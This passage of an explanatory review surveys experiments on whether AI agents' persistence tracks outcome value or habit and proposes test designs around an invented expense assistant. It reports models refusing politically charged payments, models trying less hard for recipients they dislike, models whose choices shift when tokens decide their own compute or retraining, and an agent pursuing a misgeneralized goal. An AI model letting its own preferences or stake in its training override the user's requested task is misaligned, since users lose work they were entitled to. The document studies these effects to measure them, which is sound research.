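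But the standard depends on what the learner assumes. If it believes that the odds are fixed, it will average all its results. The first option succeeds about 40 times in the first 50 trials and 10 times in the next 50, so its average is 50%, still above the other option's 20%. This learner never switches, even though it uses every result. The experimenter should therefore tell the agent at the start that the odds may change. In separate runs, the experimenter can announce the swap when it happens. If the agent understands the announcement and still keeps choosing the first option, slow learning no longer explains its behaviour.

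### Trust in a stated rule

An agent may also discount its own results because someone has told it what to expect. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models choose an opponent, Sam or Alex, before each round of rock–paper–scissors. For the first 40 rounds, choosing the easier opponent, for example Sam, gave a 70% chance of winning and a 15% chance each of tying and losing. The odds reversed for the next 40 rounds, making Alex the better choice.

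Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt tested prompts with and without a statement such as "Sam is not very good at this game", each with extended reasoning on and off. With the statement, all four models showed some insensitivity to the reversal. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost completely rigid, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 adapted better. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt report that extended reasoning did little to reduce the insensitivity.

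The rigid models might still have been trying to win. If they believed the statement, they could attribute their losses to bad luck, especially since the statement didn't suggest that Sam might improve. They might also have read it as an instruction to choose Sam. An experimenter can test for trust by making the statement seem less reliable, for instance by writing "Sam was not very good at this game last week". If a model then adapts, trust probably explains its earlier rigidity. The same problem could arise with the expense assistant if its instructions said that access errors on the form are usually temporary.

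The experimenter can also ask the model for its estimates in a copy of the conversation. A model that still puts its chance of beating Sam at 70% has a mistaken belief. If it correctly names Alex as the better choice but keeps choosing Sam, a mistaken belief can't be the explanation. The experimenter would ask the expense assistant how likely the report is to go through if it resubmits the form, and how likely if it doesn't. The difference between the two answers is its estimate of $\Delta P$.

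### Knowing without acting on it

Models sometimes work out the better action and then take another. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave the largest version of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, a choice of ten buttons with unknown average rewards. They asked it to score every button with a standard algorithm, which adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons, and press the one with the highest score. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried.

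Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. A correct estimate of the contingency therefore shows that the model has the information, but not that it uses the information to choose. The model presses the best button it has tried so far, and that choice depends on reward, so it looks more like an outcome-seeker that explores too little than an agent acting from habit.

Frequency bias, the tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the context, is closer to habit. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of random button presses and then repeated the last press up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest chose it 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance.

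Reinforcement learning weakened this bias. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model on bandit tasks and let it reason before each choice. The share of choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35% in histories with at most ten repetitions, but stayed high in histories with many.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced tasks: reinforcement learning made a small model more likely to repeat a recorded action that no longer suited the task. The models and measures differ, but the training tasks may also explain the contrast. Schmied and colleagues drew training tasks from a pool of 512 bandits with different rewards, so a model that kept pressing one button regardless of its reward earned less during training. Coding tasks in which a retry usually works do not penalize the expense assistant for repetition in this way. Its developers could add such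 a penalty by including tasks where a familiar retry stops working partway through and each further attempt reduces the reward.

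## Testing whether persistence follows the value of the outcome

A devaluation test removes an outcome's value entirely. An experimenter can also vary the value over several levels and count how many attempts the agent makes before it stops, keeping the task, the cues and the chance of success the same. An agent pursuing the outcome should make more attempts when the outcome is worth more, while an agent acting from habit should make about the same number at every level.

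In the expense example, the reports could range from $20 to $100. The form and its access error stay the same, and every submission fails, so no run ends early because the agent succeeded. Each submission costs the company $5, which gives an agent pursuing outcomes a reason to stop.

### A stopping rule

To interpret the counts, the experimenter needs to know how long a sensible outcome-seeker would continue. Suppose the agent doesn't know the chance $p$ that a submission works and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each failure makes high values of $p$ less plausible. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

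$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

This is 1/2 before the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure and 1/10 after eight.

If a filed report is worth $V$, each attempt costs $c$ and stopping is worth nothing, another attempt is worthwhile as long as

$$\frac{V}{n+2} > c.$$

The agent needs to consider only one attempt at a time, because a success ends the task and a failure makes further attempts less promising. Once an attempt isn't worth making on its own, no later one will be. The agent therefore makes $V/c - 2$ attempts, rounded up to a whole number.

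In units of $10, the fee is 0.5 and the reports are worth between 2 and 10. The table compares this outcome-seeker with an agent that habitually makes eight attempts.

| Value of the report | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by the outcome-seeker | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Attempts from habit | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The experimenter then fits a straight line, $N = \alpha + \beta V$, where the slope $\beta$ is the number of extra attempts for each extra unit of value. Here the slope is 2 for the outcome-seeker and 0 for the habitual agent. If the counts have a standard deviation of 5, then 20 runs at each of the five levels give the slope a standard error of about 0.18, small enough to tell the two agents apart. But a limit of ten attempts per run would cut the outcome-seeker's slope from 2 to 1.

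Five levels are better than two because they show whether attempts rise steadily or jump at one particular amount, which might be acting as a cue. The fee $c$ has to stay fixed as the value $V$ rises, because the outcome-seeker's behavior depends only on the ratio of $V$ to $c$ and would not change if both were multiplied by ten.

An outcome-seeker can still have a slope below 2, because the benchmark depends on its alternatives to retrying. If the agent can get the report filed with the user's help, and that outcome is worth $F$, another attempt is worthwhile only while $(V-F)/(n+2) > c$. With $V = 10$, $F = 6$ and a fee of $c = 0.5$, the agent makes six attempts, compared with 18 if it couldn't get help. If help always secures 60% of the value, the slope falls from 2 to 0.8.

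The agent's beliefs about the fault matter even more. Suppose it thinks the error is equally likely to be permanent or temporary, and that each attempt works half the time if the error is temporary. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next attempt works is $0.5/(1 + 2^n)$, which shrinks much faster than $1/(n+2)$. This agent makes four attempts for a report worth 10 and only seven for one worth 100. With the uniform prior, it would make 18 and 198. An agent that values the outcome can therefore produce a nearly flat line if it quickly concludes that the fault is permanent. To allow for this, the experimenter can ask the agent for its estimates in copies of the conversation and calculate the benchmark from the answers.

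### Effort relative to ability

An agent may also stop early because it couldn't do any better by continuing. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate effort from ability by measuring how much of its ability a model uses. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{c}^{*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{0}]}.$$

$R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c^{*}$ is the best result possible with the model's abilities. For example, if random choices produce a 15 cm tower on average, the model is able to build an 18 cm tower, and it builds a 17 cm tower, its score is 2/3. A weak model can score 1 if it gets the best result its abilities allow.

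The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results describe models that developers have long since replaced. Each model worked in a text-based world with three to five blocks. In one task, it measured the blocks with a noisy instrument and built the tallest tower it could from two of them. In another, it received the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. A third task also required building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia excerpt would interrupt the work. A fourth combined all these demands.

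To estimate ability, the researchers tested each model separately on each part of a task, such as measuring one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it had in isolation.

Most models fell short of that level, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Long conversations don't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in a single conversation.

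The score doesn't show whether effort follows value, because the value of a good tower never changes. An agent that measures every block ten times out of habit could score 1. An agent with additional goals could score low, and Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. The score is more useful for finding a ceiling, because a model that already uses all its ability when little is at stake can't improve its results when more is at stake.

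The researchers also measured persistence directly by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed once it reached a preset height, and the models could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness scores also tended to build taller towers.

The number of measurements in the separate measuring task was another indicator. Everitt and colleagues reported each model's median because some weaker models got stuck in repetition loops. The means matched the goal-directedness scores much less closely.

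Varying the value of accuracy would help to tell such loops from deliberate measuring. Suppose a model loses $V$ for each centimetre of standard error in its estimate, a single measurement has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each measurement costs $c$. After $k$ measurements, the total loss is $V\sigma/\sqrt{k} + ck$, which is smallest at

$$k = \left(\frac{V\sigma}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

For a block of 7.5 cm, $\sigma$ was 0.75 cm. With $V = 10$ and $c = 0.03$, the best number of measurements is 25, and with $V = 80$ it is 100. A model stuck in a loop would not adjust its number of measurements to $V$. The experimenter should still inspect individual runs, because a model that takes more measurements has more chances to fall into a loop, and those loops would exaggerate the effect of $V$ on the mean number of measurements.

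Everitt and colleagues tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked by telling it either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its abilities allowed. But these prompts come close to telling the model how hard to work, so the results don't show that the value of the tower influenced it.

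### Payments to liked and disliked recipients

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, varied an outcome without mentioning how important it was. In an exploratory experiment, they told three models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, such as the Chinese Communist Party or The Humane League, an animal charity. The tool for sending money always returned an error. Two other tools, for looking up addresses and checking the balance, failed half the time, which made the situation more realistic. They ran each model 50 times per recipient and counted how many times it tried to send the money before giving up.

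In separate conversations, the models rated from 0 to 100 how much they would like a $10 donation to each recipient. Mean attempts rose with mean rating, and the correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Liking accounts for only 38%, 25% and 18% of the variation between recipients (the squared correlations). Each model also had only about 16 recipients. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% interval for Claude's correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.85, and the intervals for the other two models include zero. We would also need the slope, not just the correlation, to know how many extra attempts a better-liked recipient gets.

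The user asked for the payment in the same way each time, so the model's extra attempts for recipients it liked don't come from a stronger request. The extra attempts suggest that the model's own evaluation of the outcome affects how long it tries. This experiment is one of the few that vary what the agent values separately from what the user says is at stake.

The recipient's name might still work as a cue. Betley and colleagues excluded outright refusals, but a reluctant model might not refuse and then give up at the first error. GPT-5.5 refused 47 of 50 requests to pay the Trump Campaign and 47 of 50 to pay a Democratic campaign fund, so its average for each comes from three runs. A name could also change how likely the model thinks it is to succeed. It might interpret an error in a payment to a political party as a legal block and the same error in a payment to a charity as a glitch.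 Asking the model to estimate its chance of success in copies of the conversations would test this.

When the models could choose the recipient themselves, Claude and Gemini tried more often than for any recipient named in the user's request, including those they tended to choose, so liking the recipient can't explain this result either. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect. In 68% of the runs where it could choose, Gemini was still trying when it reached the limit of 300 turns, after about 149 attempts to send the money. The limit cut short 12.5% of Gemini's runs overall, mostly in the conditions where it was most persistent, so its true differences between recipients may be larger than measured.

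### Preferred outcomes and the quality of writing

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026) measured the quality of models' writing instead of their persistence, and found no link between that quality and how much the models valued the outcome. The researchers first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. They then told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking.

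The models wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. Three other language models compared the texts written for preferred and less preferred outcomes, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts. No model reliably produced better texts for the outcomes it preferred on any of the four tasks.

A larger difference in preference didn't detectably raise the win rate either. The slope of the win rate against the difference was 0.0040 (95% interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). In a comparison with prompts that named no outcome, the slope against the outcome's own rating was 0.0047 (interval −0.0060 to 0.0154). Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people had no detectable effect.

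A flat slope means little if the models were already writing as well as they could. The researchers had abandoned standard tests of science, mathematics and coding for this reason, since even their most forceful prompt didn't raise scores on them. But on the writing tasks, an instruction to use "the maximum care and effort available" improved all four kinds of writing, so the models had room to improve, at least by the judges' standards.

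The instruction may have changed the style more than the effort, since it produced longer texts with rarer and more varied words. When the models received this instruction, 88.1% of 59 measured text features moved in the direction that the judges favoured, compared with 52.5% for preferred outcomes, which is about what chance would produce.

The models did respond to some outcomes. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, such as research on biological weapons, the models that didn't refuse wrote worse overall. Writing quality differed clearly between preferred and less preferred outcomes only when the gap in preference was very large, and that difference also seems to have come from worse writing for policies the models disliked. This pattern could arise if the models were reluctant to help with bad outcomes but didn't try harder for good ones.

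This may partly explain why the writing results differ from those of Betley and colleagues. Liking and persistence could be correlated because models give up early on recipients they dislike, while treating neutral and well-liked recipients alike. Comparing only neutral and liked recipients would test this. The experiments also differ in how directly the work leads to the outcome. Sending money to a charity is the task itself, whereas a good essay on bike lanes helps giant pandas only if it wins a competition. Even a model that cares about pandas has little reason to write better if it doubts that more effort would change the judges' decision.

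### When another goal becomes more valuable

An experimenter can also keep the value of one goal fixed and make an alternative more attractive. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapted a game in which players fill each fishing net with one kind of animal. On each turn, the player is offered some crabs, octopuses and fish and takes one kind. Taking the same kind again adds to the net, while switching to another kind empties it first. A full net earns a point.

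The offers change over time, sometimes suddenly. Suppose a net needs 20 animals and already holds 10 crabs. If every remaining turn offers one crab or five octopuses, the player needs ten more turns to fill the net with crabs but only four to fill it with octopuses. Switching is better even though it wastes the ten crabs.

The main measure was the indifference point, which is how much more valuable abandoning the current goal must be than persisting with it before the player is equally likely to do either. It is 0 for an ideal player, positive for one who persists too long and negative for one who switches too soon. The researchers ran each model 40 times and compared the results with existing data from people.

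| Player | Mean indifference point | Mean nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 38.95 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.08 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.67 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.07 |

GPT-5 persisted longer than people did, but a high indifference point is not a sign of habit. The indifference point measures how large the advantage of switching must be before an agent switches, and the steepness of the change from persisting to switching measures how strongly the choice depends on that advantage. An agent that switches reliably once the advantage exceeds 4.55 is responding to value, although it should switch at a smaller advantage.

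Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched options in only 10 of the 40 runs, and only once in each. The order of the offers changed on every turn, so it wasn't just picking the first in the list. A habit of repeating the last choice would produce nearly the same behavior, but misunderstanding the rules or failing to calculate how many turns each option would take could also explain it. Molinaro and colleagues don't report a test of the model's understanding that would separate these explanations.

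A model can persist for about as long as people do and still play differently. Qwen's indifference point was near the human one, but it filled fewer nets than people did, partly because it chose the best alternative less often when it switched. Gemini matched people on all the measures, but the original data were public and may have been in its training data.

### Consequences attached to tokens

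The fishing game's points have no consequences outside the game. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding such consequences changes what models do. Nine models chose between a gamble worth ten abstract tokens on average and a guaranteed number of tokens. The researchers then offered the same choices again and explained what the tokens would determine. For an AI recipient, they determined either how much extra computing hardware it would get or how strongly an adjustment would push its future answers towards helpful behaviour. For a human recipient, each token was worth $10.

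Eight of the nine models changed their choices in response to at least one consequence. The exception was GPT-5.6. Of the 42 comparisons that met the researchers' quality criteria, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those changes were towards the certain amount. The models differed in which consequences affected them. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person, while Claude Opus 5 responded to every consequence for an AI but not to money for a person.

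These results concern risk rather than persistence, but they complicate the prediction that an agent will make more attempts when the stakes are higher. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. If resubmitting an expense report might lock the account permanently, a cautious agent might ask for help sooner when the report is worth more, so its slope would be negative even though it was acting in pursuit of the outcome. The experimenter should make sure that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the fee, and tell the agent so.

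GPT-5.6's lack of response doesn't show that it ignored the consequences, because an agent that maximizes its average number of tokens makes the same choices whatever a token is worth. A stopping test is more informative here because the fee stays fixed as the outcome's value rises, so the balance between them changes.

Mikaelson and colleagues leave open whether the models believed any of the stakes were real. The same doubt applies to the writing competition, although language models that reviewed the reasoning in those experiments found signs of belief much more often than signs of suspicion. A comprehension question can show that an agent knows what the prompt says is at stake, but not that the agent believes the prompt.

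### Separating value from words about stakes

If an agent makes more attempts when the stakes are higher, it may be reacting to words such as "urgent" or "extremely important" rather than to the value of the outcome. In training, such words may have appeared mainly in tasks that rewarded extra work, so the agent could have formed a habit of working harder when it sees them. This could easily mislead a tester, since in the writing experiments a plea that called the essay "extremely important" improved the texts even though the outcome stayed the same. In the expense test, the tester can avoid these words and use the amount on the report to show the value.

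A large number could also be a cue to keep trying. The experimenter can test this by using two currencies and stating on the form that one dollar is worth 150 yen. A report for 6,000 yen is then worth $40, half as much as a report for $80, even though its number is much larger. With a fee of $5, the benchmark predicts 6 attempts for the 6,000-yen report and 14 for the $80 report. An agent that reacts to large numbers would make more attempts for the 6,000-yen report.

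The structure of the task can also determine how valuable the outcome is, which helps if the agent might not believe what it reads about the stakes. Suppose the assistant has to upload a receipt and the upload fails. In one version, only one of ten expense claims needs that receipt, and in the other all ten do. The agent can verify this by opening the claims, and the prompt doesn't have to mention importance.

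A flat slope may mean that the agent tries as hard as it can at every value, for example because it ignores the fee and continues until it reaches the step limit. In that case, the experimenter can test whether the agent cares about value by giving it ten submissions to divide between two blocked reports, one worth 10 and the other worth 2. Under the uniform prior, the best plan gives nine to the first and one to the second. An even split would suggest that the difference in value has little influence.

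A flat slope may also reflect a steady commitment to the user's task. An assistant might treat every report as equally worth filing, whatever the amount, because the user asked for it. If it values each report at 5 and the fee is 0.5, it makes eight attempts every time, as many as the habit produced in the earlier example. Doubling the fee distinguishes the two, because only the assistant that values the reports would then make fewer attempts.

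| What drives the attempts | Report worth 2, fee 0.5 | Report worth 10, fee 0.5 | Report worth 10, fee 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount on the report | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Steady commitment, with every report valued at 5 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Habit | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The committed assistant makes fewer attempts when the fee for each one is higher, while the habitual assistant makes as many as before. If the committed assistant is so committed that it disregards the fee, this comparison won't distinguish it from a habitual one either. The locked-account test still can, because that assistant has no reason to keep submitting the report when retrying is useless.

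## Comparing the behaviour of checkpoints with different training

The tests so far can show whether a finished agent's persistence depends on the outcome, but not that agentic training made it that way, since the model may have behaved the same before that training. *Echo Chamber* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that a model learned in pretraining, so a habit that seems to come from training on coding tasks may have formed in pretraining. To attribute a change to agentic training, the experimenter has to run the same test on the chat checkpoint and on the agent checkpoint that developers made from it.

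### A difference between differences

Suppose the chat checkpoint makes 3 attempts when the user wants the expense report filed and 1 when nobody needs it. The table adds two agent checkpoints that training might have produced.

| Checkpoint | Attempts, report wanted | Attempts, report worthless | Difference | Devaluation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Agent, if persistence ignores value | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.47 |
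| Agent, if persistence depends on value | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.10 |

With $N_v$ for attempts at a wanted report and $N_d$ for attempts at a worthless one, the effect of training on sensitivity to value is

$$(N_v^{\text{agent}} - N_d^{\text{agent}}) - (N_v^{\text{chat}} - N_d^{\text{chat}}).$$

This is 1 − 2 = −1 for the agent at 9 and 8, and 8 − 2 = 6 for the agent at 9 and 1. A tester who used only wanted reports would find that both agents gained six attempts. On worthless reports, the agent at 9 and 1 gained no attempts, while the agent at 9 and 8 gained seven, so the second agent's new persistence does not depend on a report's value.

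If each of the four averages comes from 100 runs with a standard deviation of 5, its standard error is 0.5, and the standard error of the whole expression is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5^2} = 1$. The 95% intervals are then about 4 to 8 for the estimate of 6 and about −3 to 1 for the estimate of −1.

The result also depends on whether the experimenter compares differences or ratios. Suppose the chat checkpoint averages 3 and 1 attempts in the two versions, and an agent checkpoint averages 9 and 3. The difference between differences is 6 − 2 = 4, which looks like greater sensitivity to value, but the devaluation index is 0.25 for both checkpoints because the agent checkpoint makes three times as many attempts in each version. Experimenters should report all four averages so readers can see which kind of change occurred.

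A before-and-after comparison can't show which part of the training mattered, because the agent checkpoint also went through more updates, longer episodes and perhaps a new prompt format. To separate the effects, the experimenter can train copies of the chat checkpoint in different environments. One copy could practise coding tasks in which a retry usually works, while another practises the same tasks for the same number of updates, but with half the errors permanent and a small penalty for each retry. If only the first copy starts to ignore the value of outcomes, the rewarded retries are the likely cause. Each copy needs several training runs, because results can vary between runs.

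*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) used a similar control, comparing training methods on copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, trained only on mathematics. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other subjects, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

Training in varied environments doesn't necessarily prevent habits. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on household tasks, science experiments and online shopping together. After the task changed, later checkpoints still repeated an unsuitable action more often than earlier ones.

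### Different actions lead to different states

Even with the same form and the same user, two checkpoints soon face different situations. The agent checkpoint might read on the help page, before submitting the report, that access errors often clear up. The chat checkpoint might enter the wrong date and never reach the access error. The number of attempts would then depend on each checkpoint's earlier actions as well as its response to the error.

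Dropping the runs that never reach the error doesn't solve this. If the chat checkpoint gets that far only on easy forms, the experimenter ends up comparing its behaviour on easy forms with the agent checkpoint's behaviour on all forms.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares an agent before and after a change by running both versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. Each pair of runs starts out identical, so researchers can compare the two versions at the first step where the runs differ. After that step, the versions face different situations, which makes the method unsuitable for counting a long series of attempts.

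### Checkpoint handoff

In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) let one checkpoint (the reacher) act first and another (the solver) continue from an exact copy of the resulting state. Each role can go to a checkpoint trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or to one trained further with reinforcement learning (RL), which gives four combinations.

If $J(W,R)$ is the success rate with reacher $W$ and solver $R$, the interaction is

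$$I = [J(\text{RL},\text{RL}) - J(\text{RL},\text{SFT})] - [J(\text{SFT},\text{RL}) - J(\text{SFT},\text{SFT})].$$

A positive $I$ means that switching to the RL solver helps more when the RL checkpoint also acted first.

They used two benchmarks. In TravelPlanner, an agent collects travel information and writes a plan. The handoff came just before the reacher's final response, and the solver could make up to four decisions. In ALFWorld, the text-based household environment, the handoff came when the reacher was exactly two actions from success, which they checked by trying every available pair of actions. Each solver then had two actions to finish. TravelPlanner had 180 tasks for each model size, and each ALFWorld set had 30 tasks with four runs per combination. The table gives success rates in percent, with the reacher named before the solver.

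| Setting | SFT, SFT | SFT, RL | RL, SFT | RL, RL | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.1 | 14.4 | 7.8 | 33.9 | 17.8 (9.4 to 26.1) |
| TravelPlanner, 3 billion | 12.2 | 24.4 | 22.2 | 48.9 | 14.4 (6.1 to 22.8) |
| TravelPlanner, 7 billion | 20.0 | 29.4 | 38.9 | 58.9 | 10.6 (0.6 to 20.6) |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43.3 | 65.0 | 17.5 (6.7 to 27.5) |
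| ALFWorld, new rooms | 5.8 | 12.5 | 48.3 | 79.2 | 24.2 (13.3 to 35.0) |

The interaction is positive in every setting, but it can be positive even if the RL solver's advantage is no larger in states that the RL reacher produced. A better solver can help only in runs that get within two actions of success, and in ALFWorld's new rooms the RL reacher got that far in 82.5% of runs and the SFT reacher in 13.3%. From identical copies of the 115 states that either reacher produced, the RL solver finished 95.7% of tasks and the SFT solver 56.5%.

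The RL solver's advantage was 37.4 percentage points in states from the RL reacher and 50.0 in states from the SFT reacher. The interaction therefore splits into two parts:

$$(0.825 - 0.133)\times 37.4 + 0.133 \times (37.4 - 50.0) \approx 25.9 - 1.7 = 24.2.$$

The more frequent arrivals account for all of the difference. Using only the runs that arrived would have given an estimate of −12.6 points, with a wide interval (−45.8 to 22.7) because the SFT reacher arrived in only 16 runs, from six tasks.

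Liu and Qian compared supervised checkpoints with reinforcement-trained ones, all from the Qwen family, so their results don't show how agentic training changes a chat checkpoint. They also measured success, which can come from a good habit as easily as from pursuing an outcome. Their procedure can be adapted to study the effect of agentic training and to distinguish habit from the pursuit of outcomes.

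### Handing over the expense report

In the expense assistant example, either the chat checkpoint or the agent checkpoint fills in the form. Just before the first submission, the experimenter copies the conversation and the state of the website, then adds one of the two messages from the devaluation test, about either this claim or last month's. Each checkpoint continues from both versions and gets the same access error every time, while the experimenter counts its attempts. Either checkpoint can fill in the form and either can continue, so the two messages make eight conditions. In this invented example, when the same checkpoint fills in the form and continues, the results agree with the first two rows of the earlier table.

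| Filled in the form | Continued | Attempts, report wanted | Attempts, report worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 3 | 1 |
| Chat | Agent | 8 | 7 |
| Agent | Chat | 4 | 2 |
| Agent | Agent | 9 | 8 |

When the agent checkpoint continues the task, it makes five more attempts than the chat checkpoint if the report is wanted and six more if it is worthless, whichever checkpoint filled in the form. Changing which checkpoint filled in the form adds only one attempt. Most of the difference therefore comes from how the agent checkpoint responds to the same state. If the agent checkpoint had made 9 attempts after its own preparation but only 4 after the chat checkpoint's, the experimenter would look for the cause in the preparation, such as the visit to the help page.

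Liu and Qian count runs that never reach the handoff as failures, which makes sense for measuring success. In a test of persistence, counting these runs as zero attempts would make a checkpoint that can't fill in the form look like one that gives up easily. Researchers should instead report how often each checkpoint reaches the handoff, and compare attempts only between copies of the same state.

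Continuing from another model's history can also disrupt an agent. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained simulated robots and had each one take over partway through another's successful run. Humanoid robots trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests and 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO-trained robots. Four-legged robots, which are harder to tip over, failed only about 4% of the time after a takeover. The conditions in which a checkpoint continues from its own history are therefore an essential control.

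### Cues that an agent's own behaviour creates

An agent may fail after a takeover because it learned cues that work only on its usual path. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In its main example, an agent in a maze sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end, so it seems to need to remember the signal. The right goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong goal gives −1, and each step subtracts 0.1.

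A trained agent always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. Its location then shows which goal is correct, so it can forget the signal without losing reward. The researchers tested this by adding ice that pushed the agent from one route onto the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal.

To define the problem, let $\Phi(s)$ be the features of state $s$ that the agent retains, and let $\pi$ be its policy, the rule by which it acts. Its picture of the rewards is confounded if, for some state and action $a$,

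$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a).$$

The left side is the reward that goes with the features when the agent's own behaviour produces them. On the right, $\mathrm{do}$ means that something other than the agent's behaviour sets them. An agent that reaches the green goal by itself has seen the green signal and earns 1, but if the experimenter places it there, it earns 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

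The results of comparing checkpoints can depend on when in training they were saved. The PPO agents' scores on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once the agents had settled on their routes. A tester with only the first and last checkpoints would miss the intermediate versions that coped better with the ice.

More varied experience reduced the problem. DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, still handled the ice when it stored 100,000 steps, but got worse when it stored 10,000. PPO agents also kept their ability when random moves replaced 20% of their actions. Random moves weren't enough in another environment, where the agent always picked up a key on its way to a door and learned to infer from its location that it had the key.

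Suau and colleagues call these shortcuts habits, but an agent that takes a wrong turn on the ice may still be pursuing outcomes. It may be heading for the goal where it expects a reward, but basing that expectation on its location instead of the signal. In the outcome-seeking rule, its estimate of $P$ would be wrong.

Agentic reinforcement learning trains language-model agents on states that their own actions produce, as *SENTINEL* (2026) notes. This meets one condition for policy confounding but does not show that the agents develop it. Suau and colleagues do not cover realistic settings, although *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites the robot takeovers as part of the evidence for policy confounding.

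In coding tasks, the assistant might learn to restart a service before each retry. Retries would then usually work, so it would no longer need to check whether the service was running. One test is to have it take over a run in which the chat checkpoint never restarted the service. If it retries without checking, it is assuming the service is running, which its own restarts used to ensure.

### From a coin game to sequences of training

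Earlier experiments changed the environment instead of the agent's path through it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

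Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere.

The experiments also show why a baseline is needed, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could have arisen just because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

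The agent could be moving right out of habit or in pursuit of a goal, and one test makes habit more plausible. PPO trains an actor, which chooses moves, alongside a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its moves didn't follow the critic's estimates. This is weaker evidence of habit than it may seem, because the critic only guides training, and the actor could have learned its own goal of getting as far right as possible.

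Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history shapes such preferences. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on one object and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, testing 276 pairs 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first.

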